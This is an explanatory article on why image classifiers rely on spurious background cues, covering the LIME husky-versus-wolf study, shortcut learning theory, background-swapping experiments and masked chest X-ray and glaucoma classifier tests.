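# Explaining classifier errors: spurious background cues and local explanation methods

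## A husky classified as a wolf: the error, the explanation and the terms

An image classifier is a trained model that scores a photograph for each of several classes and predicts the class with the highest score. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that turns pixels into scores, by adjusting the model until its predictions match the labels on a set of example photographs. Any feature that helps match the labels can become part of that rule, even if it isn't part of the photograph's subject. If most of the wolves in the examples stand in snow, the model can learn to treat snow as evidence of a wolf.

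Researchers call such a feature a *spurious cue*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to the class. A *core feature*, such as the shape of a wolf's muzzle, belongs to the class itself. Spurious cues are also called shortcuts, confounders or Clever Hans features. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the people who questioned it. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to machine learning.

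A person cannot tell from a prediction alone, right or wrong, which feature produced it. A *local explanation* is an attempt to identify what produced one prediction on one input, rather than to explain the whole classifier. For images, it is usually an *attribution*, which gives each region of the picture a number for its contribution to the prediction. These numbers can be drawn over the picture as a heatmap. LIME, a widely known method of this kind, repeatedly hides parts of the picture and records how the classifier's score changes.

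### The experiment

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and tried it, among other things, on a classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They did not train a neural network on these photographs. They passed each one through Inception, a network that Google had already trained to recognise objects, took the numbers that come out of an early stage of it (the first max-pooling layer), and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. A logistic regression multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a probability:

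p(wolf) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z is the list of numbers from Inception, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training on the 20 photographs set only w and b.

The researchers then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" if the picture had snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

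The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, since the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students answered whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. The explanation for the misclassified husky shows the patches that counted towards "wolf", which are mostly snow, and covers the rest in grey.

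Three evaluators independently read each student's reasoning and decided by majority whether it mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow, though those 12 also speculated about other patterns. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

### A classifier made bad on purpose

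Later writers often describe this as an accident involving a neural network. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) describes the researchers training a network that reached reasonable accuracy but turned out to rely on snow. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also attributes the snow cue to "the trained network". *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms* states that the wolves "had been systematically photographed against a snowy background", without mentioning that anyone selected the photographs. Even UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a news item about a talk by Singh, one of the researchers, presents the classifier as something a student made in a few hours that "seemed to work—at first". The longer version from UCI Applied Innovation never mentions that the fault was deliberate.

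Ribeiro and colleagues write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to see whether the subjects could detect the problem. The paper's discussion of the results refers loosely to what "the neural network" was using, which invites confusion, because Inception only supplied the measurements and a logistic regression did the classifying. The rule "snow means wolf" fits the labels of all 20 training photographs, as does any correct rule about the animals, so the labels did not favour a rule about the animals. The researchers took the measurements from an early stage of Inception, so the logistic regression received nothing that the later stages had learned about dogs. That early stage mostly registers colours, edges and textures at each place in the picture, which probably made a pale strip of ground easier to pick up than the shape of a head.

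The retelling resembles an older legend in which an army trains a neural network to find tanks and discovers that it has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions going back to 1992, concludes that this probably never happened. The essay also quotes a 2017 article that presents the wolf classifier as an accident, and corrects that account using the original paper.

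LIME's inventors arranged the husky error deliberately and tested whether other people could find it. The example is therefore not evidence of how often classifiers make this kind of error by accident, or of LIME uncovering an error that its inventors had missed.

Similar accidents do happen, though. Internet photographs often show a subject in the same kind of setting because photographers stage and select their pictures. *Putting deep learning in perspective for pest management scientists* gives the example of insects that are hard to tell apart but were photographed against clearly different backgrounds. One species of grasshopper sits against a nearly uniform background, while a locust and a leafhopper sit on leaves.

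Ribeiro and colleagues also report a text classifier that learned spurious cues by accident. They trained it on a standard public dataset to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% *held-out accuracy* (accuracy on examples kept out of training). The explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting", which comes from the message header, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers tested the same classifier on web pages about the two subjects, 819 for each, its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and carry the same spurious cues, so the held-out test did not reveal the problem. The husky classifier would also pass such a test if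 the new photographs all followed the snow pattern, because a rule based on snow would make no mistakes on them.

### Limits of the before-and-after design

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that their sample was small, but chance is still a poor explanation for the rise in students who named snow. The paper gives only totals, which imply that at least 13 students started naming snow on the second round and at most 2 stopped. The least favourable split that fits is 15 who started against 2 who stopped. If each change of mind had been a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would turn up about twice in a thousand tries. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the drop in trust. The least favourable split there is 10 students who lost trust against 3 who gained it, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided about 9 times in a hundred.

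The students very probably did change their minds about the snow, but it is harder to say whether the explanations were the cause. The same people answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group looked at the ten photographs again without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, and they could have taken the repeated questions as a hint that their first answers had missed something. The photographs also made the snow easier to notice than it would be in practice. Only two of the ten broke the pattern of wolves with snow and huskies without it, and the classifier got only those two wrong, so a careful student could have worked out the rule from the predictions alone. Nearly half had already suspected it before seeing the explanations. Snow is also large, visible and easy to name, so the result does not carry over to a cue that a person would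 not recognise even when looking at the right region.

Another weakness of the trust figures is that the students judged only one classifier, a bad one, so less trust always counted as the better answer. A student who came to distrust any classifier after seeing any heatmap would have counted as a success. An experiment needs both good and bad classifiers to test whether explanations help people tell them apart. The same paper's studies with crowd workers come closer to that.

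Van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, rebuilt only the classifier half of the experiment, without human subjects. The original images and settings were not available, so van Busschbach collected 30 new photographs, trained on 20 of them and fitted the logistic regression directly to the pixel colours instead of to features from Inception. The classifier correctly labelled seven of the remaining ten photographs, which followed the same snow pattern. As in the original, it labelled a husky in snow a wolf, and LIME's explanation gave most of the weight to snowy patches, including one in the upper left. The explanation for a wolf in snow also picked out snow, along with one of the wolf's legs.

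For an ordinary husky photograph, however, LIME gave every region a weight of zero. It had greyed out parts of the picture, which can remove snow but never add it, so the classifier labelled every altered version "husky" and there was no change to explain. The highlighted regions also shifted somewhat with the random seed and the colour used to cover them. This is a loose replication of a very small experiment, but it suggests that the famous husky picture is a favourable case for LIME, because the classifier relied on something in the photograph that LIME could remove.

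### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define an explanation's *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its *plausibility* as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations of the model's predictions by imitating ones that people wrote. These explanations will sound sensible, but nothing connects them to how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and describe a judge who reads one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's actual reasons. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*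 (2025) draws the same distinction for the reasoning that language models write out.

The husky example shows that an explanation's plausibility depends on how it is measured. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes two common methods: researchers compare the highlighted parts with those that human annotators marked, or they ask people directly. Someone asked to mark what makes the animal a husky would presumably mark its face and coat, so a heatmap over the snow scores badly by the first method. Yet after seeing the heatmaps, 25 of the 27 students named the snow. They were convinced that the classifier relied on it and found it an absurd reason to call something a wolf. Together, these judgments let a person catch the error. A heatmap over the muzzle would have looked better but hidden this classifier's fault.

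Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can check it by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. In the husky experiment, the researchers could make a rough check because they had built the snow into the training data and had seen the classifier follow it on 60 photographs. For most classifiers, no such check is possible, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would also give up the search for strictly faithful explanations, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model,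 task or kind of input.

This leaves three questions about the husky that are easy to confuse: why the classifier came to use the snow, whether the explanation is faithful in attributing the prediction to the snow, and whether seeing the explanation helps anyone. The training photographs help explain why the classifier uses snow, and their imbalance does not depend on LIME. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the classifier, regardless of how people respond to it. Whether anyone benefits depends on what people do with the explanation, and an experiment on people cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

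Jacovi and Goldberg make that last point with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model works. The same objection applies to the husky experiment, because a program that highlighted the bottom strip of every photograph without consulting the classifier would also have drawn the students' attention to the snow.

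## How training makes a classifier rely on the background

Training adjusts a classifier to make its average error on the labelled examples as small as possible. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, write that average as

L(W) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; W))

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ is one photograph, yᵢ is its label, and f is the classifier with weights W. The loss ℓ is larger when the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. Training by minimising this loss over the N examples is called empirical risk minimisation. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and makes a small change to each weight to lower the loss on that batch.

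Every photograph counts equally in the average training loss, so a rule that fails on a few photographs raises that loss only slightly, even if those few are all of the same kind.

### A worked example with 1,000 photographs

Suppose a training set holds 500 wolves and 500 huskies, and that 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies stand on snow. The animal and the background together define four groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, likewise defines groups by class label and spurious attribute. The *majority groups*, where the background agrees with the label, are the 475 wolves on snow and the 475 huskies off it. The *minority groups* are the 25 wolves off snow and the 25 huskies on it.

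A classifier could learn either "snow means wolf" or a rule that uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time in every group.

| Photographs | Number | "Snow means wolf" | Rule based on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Huskies off snow | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Wolves off snow | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Huskies on snow | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Whole training set | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
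| New photographs, snow equally common for both animals | any | 50% | 90% |

The snow rule makes 50 errors in training and the animal rule makes 100, so training favors the snow rule. The snow rule is also more accurate on held-out photographs with the same proportions, at 95% against 90%. But it is the worse rule if the classifier is then used where snow is equally common for both animals.

*Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, reverses the ranking. It is 0% for the classifier that relies on snow and 90% for the one that relies on the animal. Computing it requires labels for both the background and the animal in each test photograph, and most datasets have no background labels.

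A classifier could also combine the two kinds of evidence, but here that would not make it more accurate on the minority groups. If the two rules make their errors independently, snow gives odds of 19 to 1 for "wolf", while the animal rule gives odds of only 9 to 1 for its answer. When the rules disagree, the combined odds still favour the snow rule's answer by about 2 to 1. The best combination therefore predicts the same label as the snow rule on every photograph and differs only in its confidence.

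If the animal rule were right 99% of the time, it would make 10 errors compared with the snow rule's 50, so it would have the lower average error. A trained network may still rely on the snow in that case, so average error only partly explains why classifiers rely on the background.

### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on held-out data but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. They connect the idea to earlier work on dataset bias, to the tank legend and Clever Hans, and to animal psychology, where rats in a maze once seemed to tell colours apart but were actually smelling the paint.

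"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives an example with pictures of stars and moons. In training, every star appeared at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. A small network classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures: the shape, the location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data identifies shape as the intended rule.

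The network in this experiment was fully connected, meaning that it had separate weights for every position in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere. A classifier's design and its data therefore both affect what it learns.

Background cues often arise even when the people collecting the photographs made no mistake. Cows graze on grass, so most photographs of cows show grass, and this would still be true of a collection a thousand times larger. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that enlarging a dataset does not by itself remove shortcuts.

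### Simplicity bias and the order of learning

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules before complex ones, or instead of them. Shah and colleagues tested it in 2020 with an experiment that *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes and revisits. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their predictions. This was still true with larger networks and after several standard remedies.

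In the 2026 work, the strongest components of what the networks had learned showed that the networks generally do pick up the vehicle half. Perhaps a network can learn a feature that doesn't determine its predictions.

Both halves of those images predicted the label perfectly, so the experiment shows only which feature training favors when two are equally accurate. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, on images where texture matters most, networks learned from a few low-frequency components (gradual changes across the picture), even though the many components carrying fine detail predicted the labels better. As in the wolf example with a 99% animal rule, a network can come to rely on the simpler feature even when it is less accurate.

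Fazla and Hashemi tracked the order in which a standard image network learned features from Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Every few passes through the training data, they gave the network the full picture, the bird alone and the background alone. For land birds on land, the largest group, its output settled much sooner for the background alone than for the bird alone.

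They also derive a condition under which the spurious feature comes first:

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of examples in the majority groups. With α = 0.95, as in the wolf example, snow needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the animal. With α = 0.5 the left side is zero and snow cannot come first, however strong it is. When the condition holds, there is an early period in which the expected loss is lower than that of a coin toss on majority examples and higher on minority examples.

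The proof uses an approximation of a network and covers only the start of training. It also leaves the two strengths unknown, so counting the photographs in a real dataset is not enough to check the condition.

### A proof that the spurious feature can win

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow training further. Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is

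y = −x₁x₂

so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. Neither number predicts anything alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples, which makes λ the minority share. The remaining numbers are noise. In terms of the wolves, x₃ is the snow, and x₁ and x₂ are two features of the animal that are informative only together.

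The classifier is a network with one hidden layer of p neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) · Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

The sign of f(x) is the prediction. Each neuron has input weights wⱼ and an output weight aⱼ, which start small and random. SGD trains both layers on a fresh batch at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar track how much of each neuron's input weight points towards the XOR signal and how much towards x₃, and find three phases of training.

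1. At the start, some neurons push the prediction against the spurious feature, because their weight on x₃ and their output weight have opposite signs. A very short first phase brings the signs into line.
2. The weight on x₃ then grows exponentially, since each step adds an amount proportional to its current size. The signal also grows by a constant factor per step, but it gets a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about 1/√d. By the end of this phase, the prediction equals x₃ on almost every input.
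3. During the third phase, which takes up most of training, growth of the spurious weight slows and the signal stays suppressed.

In the third phase, the spurious weight w changes at each step by roughly

η · w · (1 − λ − ψ(γ))

where η is the step size, γ measures how strongly the network predicts from x₃, and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ) turns that into a probability. The bracket is positive as long as the network's confidence in x₃ is below the feature's true reliability, 1 − λ. Meanwhile, the main term in the signal's growth carries a factor of e^−γ, which shrinks quickly as γ rises. The network already classifies the majority examples correctly and confidently, so they produce almost no error for the signal to correct, and there are too few minority examples to make up for it.

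The theorem states that, as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group. This happens within roughly the number of training steps that would be enough to learn XOR if x₃ carried no information. The spurious feature therefore keeps the network from learning XOR in that time.

The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share must shrink towards zero as the inputs get larger. A fixed 5% share, as in the wolf example, does not meet that condition. The model is also far simpler than a photograph classifier, with a single hidden layer, inputs of +1 and −1, one signal feature and one spurious feature.

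### When the minority share stays constant

With a constant λ, the bracket in the formula eventually reaches zero. For λ = 0.05, that happens when the network's confidence in x₃ is 95%, which equals x₃'s reliability. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with large enough minority shares, the weight on x₃ rose past this point and then fell, and some neurons picked up the XOR signal at around step 500. At large shares, the network eventually classified both groups correctly but retained the spurious feature, with some neurons carrying the signal and others carrying x₃. Certain methods for retraining a classifier rely on this division.

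Their calculation for a single idealised neuron gives the rate at which the signal catches up:

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.28 for a minority share of 5% and 0.09 for 1%, so the signal would take roughly three times as long at 1%. A few counterexamples may therefore be enough in principle but too few for the available training time. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this evidence as preliminary, and they have no proof for the full network.

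Chou and Hoang's *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) also suggests that a constant minority of examples that contradict the shortcut can be enough for a network to learn the real task. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. When the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, 23 of 30 two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy on examples where the two disagreed. None of the one-layer networks with a single attention head did.

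Chou and Hoang's explanation starts from the same effect that suppresses the signal in the theorem. Once the network classifies the majority examples correctly, they have little effect on further training. The minority examples then produce most of the remaining error, and a network with enough capacity can reorganise to fit them. Chou and Hoang support this explanation with measurements but did not test the cause by intervening. They also counted a network as successful if it reached perfect accuracy at any recorded point. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 15 of 21 successful networks later moved back towards relying on the shortcut.

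The two-layer networks did worst, with no successes in 30, when the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time and so gave no information. The task is evidently hard to learn even without a misleading cue, so this result does not show that photograph collections should be less balanced.

### When more data changes the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule is wrong or unsure:

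total cost = L(rule) + N · (average cost per label)

L(rule) is the length of the rule in bits, and N is the number of examples. The first part is counted once, while the second grows with every example. With few examples, a short, inaccurate rule gives the smallest total. With more examples, a longer rule can give a smaller total if it predicts better.

In the wolf example, the snow rule is right 95% of the time, so each label takes about 0.29 bits to encode. With an animal rule that is right 99% of the time, each label takes about 0.08 bits. If the animal rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the snow rule (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would give the shorter total description beyond about 4,900 photographs. An animal rule that is right only 90% of the time would need about 0.47 bits per label, so its total would fall further behind the snow rule's with each photograph.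 More photographs with the same proportions help only if the animal predicts the labels better than the snow does.

More data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues consider a third kind of rule that uses the core feature along with complicated clues about where each example came from. Such a rule may fit the training data best but fail on examples from a new source. When data are limited, its better fit doesn't make up for its length, so the classifier learns the simpler, reliable rule. Past a certain amount of data, the better fit outweighs the length, and the classifier learns the complicated rule instead.

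The theory was tested on networks trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The colour of the digit was a simple spurious cue, and small watermarks drawn from a bank of patterns were a complicated one. Across different settings, the dataset size at which the networks switched between features correlated at 0.976 with the size the theory predicted. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

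The agreement is impressive but less surprising than it sounds, because the theory predicts which feature a network will use partly from how quickly similar networks learn each feature. Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule by training networks on one feature at a time and measuring how much data the networks need to learn it. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, while a real photograph contains many overlapping clues.

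### The effect of the optimizer

The optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, also affects which feature the classifier relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer. A network trained with SGD tends to learn features one after another, strongest first. Muon evens out the strong and weak directions in each update, so the network learns the features at the same time.

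In one experiment, researchers used two optimizers, SGD and Muon, to train networks on handwritten digits. They added one pixel to each training picture, at a position that identified the digit, then tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was fairly dim, SGD reached the higher peak accuracy because the digit was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. As the pixel got brighter, Muon became more accurate than SGD, because SGD learned mainly the pixel while Muon still learned some of the digit too.

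This result contradicts earlier claims that simplicity bias always makes SGD worse when a spurious cue is present. It also shows that a network may not learn a cue first just because the cue looks trivial to a person. However, the comparison uses each network at its best point in training, and someone without test pictures that lack the spurious pixel would not know when to stop.

### When the background is legitimate evidence

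Backgrounds often help to identify things, so a classifier that ignored them would lose information. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) give the example of a particular dog that is almost impossible to identify without its owners in the picture. They also show that a background can mislead, with a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa that someone could take for a snow leopard. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that removing natural backgrounds lowered recognition by about 12 to 16 percentage points.

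Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other. By that definition, snow is a spurious cue for wolves even where it predicts them reliably. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that such correlations can be stable and useful. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one can help predict the other.

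Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found that only 12 used causation to define a spurious correlation. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could cause harm (80), or was not one a person would use (53). Some papers gave more than one reason. These standards can conflict. For example, a medical classifier might be valuable because it uses a sign that doctors overlook.

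The definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* has a similar problem, because it describes a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the class, even though the attribute does predict it in the training data. The definition can hold only for some other set of examples, and Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely specify which one. No classifier can work on every possible set, because someone could assemble photographs in which any given cue fails.

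Whether snow is spurious therefore depends on where people will use the classifier and which errors matter to them. The snow rule's accuracy equals the share of photographs that follow the snow pattern, so it is more accurate than the animal rule, which is right 90% of the time, wherever that share is above 90%. In a park where the share stays at 95%, the snow rule would make half as many errors as the animal rule. But it would label every husky on snow a wolf, which would be unacceptable if rangers used the classifier to decide which animals to trap.

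## Measuring reliance on the background by altering the image

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on snow is to change the snow and leave the animal unchanged. If replacing the snow with grass lowers the "wolf" score for the same husky, the snow was contributing to that score. This test requires only the altered images and the classifier, without an explanation method.

### Swapping backgrounds

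In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, with 450 test photographs in each. Pasting can itself disturb a classifier, for example by leaving a badly cut edge, so they made two sets of pasted pictures. In one set, each object's background came from another photograph of its own class, and in the other it came from a class chosen at random. Both sets contain the same objects, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's class.

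These are the results for ResNet-50, a common image network, trained either on the nine classes or on all of ImageNet:

| Test pictures | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

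Accuracy on the two pasted sets differs by 14.3 percentage points for the first network and 6.0 for the second. Other networks also lost up to 22 points when the background's class changed. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the dependence. When they varied the number of training photographs of the nine classes by a factor of sixteen, the difference in accuracy hardly changed. This agrees with the argument that a larger collection of the same kind does not remove a shortcut.

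They also trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these networks classified 40 to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that the backgrounds in the photographs predict the class. It does not show that a network trained on whole photographs uses the backgrounds, but the results with the pasted pictures do.

Two other figures from the same experiments are easy to misread. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. They were searching for the worst case, and an ordinary change of scene causes far fewer errors. They also concluded that a standard classifier needs the background for about 35% of images, because it classified the original correctly but got the object wrong on a random background. That 35% would also include any objects the classifier missed because they were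 poorly cut out.

The Waterbirds dataset uses the same technique to create a spurious cue in its training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) pasted birds from one collection of photographs onto land and water scenes from another. About 95% of the birds in the 4,795 training pictures have the matching background, which leaves 56 water birds on land and 184 land birds on water. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst combination. Because the researchers chose each background, they could compute this worst-group accuracy without having to label the scenes.

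Swapping the background replaces everything around the object at once, so it can show that a wolf's surroundings affect the prediction, but not whether the snow, the trees or the light caused the effect.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

Covering part of an image requires no new background, only an outline of the object. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public dataset. They trained classifiers to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion). They made five versions of the dataset and trained separate classifiers on each:

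- the full X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the X-ray with the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They evaluated each classifier by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

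Classifiers did well on all five versions when trained and tested on the same one. For effusion, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. Even with the whole rectangle around the lungs missing, the lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia.

An AUC of 0.5 is too low a baseline here, since an X-ray without lungs may still reveal a patient's age or sex. Sourget and colleagues therefore fitted logistic regressions using only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. These reached AUCs of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for cardiomegaly. The image classifiers did better, so the area outside the lungs must hold more information than those three variables.

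Classifiers trained on masked X-rays, like the networks trained on backgrounds alone, show only what information is available in the images. To learn what an ordinary classifier uses, the researchers took classifiers trained on full X-rays and tested them on masked ones. For every condition, these classifiers did better on X-rays without lungs than on lungs alone. With only the lungs visible, the AUC for some conditions was near or below 0.5, and it rose considerably when the rectangle around the lungs was visible too.

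The classifiers may have failed on lungs alone partly because those images were unfamiliar, so the result does not establish that they ignored the lungs. A pair of lungs cut out against black is unlike anything in the training data, whereas an X-ray with lung-shaped holes keeps much of its usual appearance. The network's internal representations fit this explanation. On average, those of the X-rays without lungs had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to those of the full images, compared with 0.76 for lungs alone.

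The lung outline also doesn't fully separate relevant from irrelevant areas. The heart lies outside it, so blacking out the lungs leaves the main sign of cardiomegaly visible. Effusion collects in the space around the lungs and can remain visible too. Blacking out the whole rectangle removes much more of this evidence, so the high scores on that version are harder to explain by real signs of disease.

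Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 X-rays, three for each combination of condition and version. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found 2 of them. Both were in images with the lungs blacked out along their outline, and one was an enlarged heart. The classifiers were evidently using something that the resident did not recognize as a sign of disease. But there was only one reader, who did not know the direction of the beam and also found the full X-rays difficult. The classifiers may still have been using a genuine sign of disease that doctors overlook.

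The researchers then applied SHAP, an attribution method that hides patches of an image and divides the change in the score among them. For cardiomegaly, it highlighted a pacemaker as well as the heart. Pacemakers are more common in people with heart disease but do not enlarge the heart, so a person can recognise this cue and address it. On X-rays with the lungs masked out, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the image, and nobody could see why the classifier would use them. Masking had shown that there was usable information outside the lungs, and SHAP showed where it was, but neither method identified the cue.

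### The glaucoma classifiers

The same tests looked more reassuring on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from a dataset called Chákṣu. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and in particular from the size of the cup at its centre relative to the whole disc. Classifiers trained and tested on the same version had these AUCs:

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
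| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only the rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc blacked out | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc blacked out | 0.44 |

The classifiers were close to guessing without the disc and did best with nothing else, as a doctor would hope.

Sourget and colleagues then changed the mask size for one class at a time. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC of the classifier trained on discs rose to 1.0. The classifier apparently treated a larger disc as evidence of glaucoma, although disc size alone is not an indicator of the disease. Masking can show that a classifier relies on a region, but not that it uses the right feature within it. This classifier was trained only on discs cut out against black, which makes their size unusually easy to measure, so one trained on full photographs may depend less on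 size.

### Editing a disease into an X-ray

Image generators can change one thing in a picture and leave most of the rest intact. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) combined two existing models into a tool that takes a real chest X-ray and a written request, such as adding pneumonia, and returns an edited version. They used it to look for a different kind of spurious cue, in which one disease raises a classifier's score for another because patients often have both.

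The researchers first had a radiologist and a radiology resident check 800 edited X-rays. About 93% looked realistic. For six of the eight conditions, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99% of cases. The tool was less reliable at adding emphysema and lung nodules, so they dropped those two.

They then added one condition at a time to X-rays without any findings and measured how far each classifier's scores rose, in percentiles of their usual distribution. In every classifier they tested, adding one condition also affected the scores for others. Ark+, a large pre-trained model, depended least on such cues, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, another large model, the scores for pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 points.

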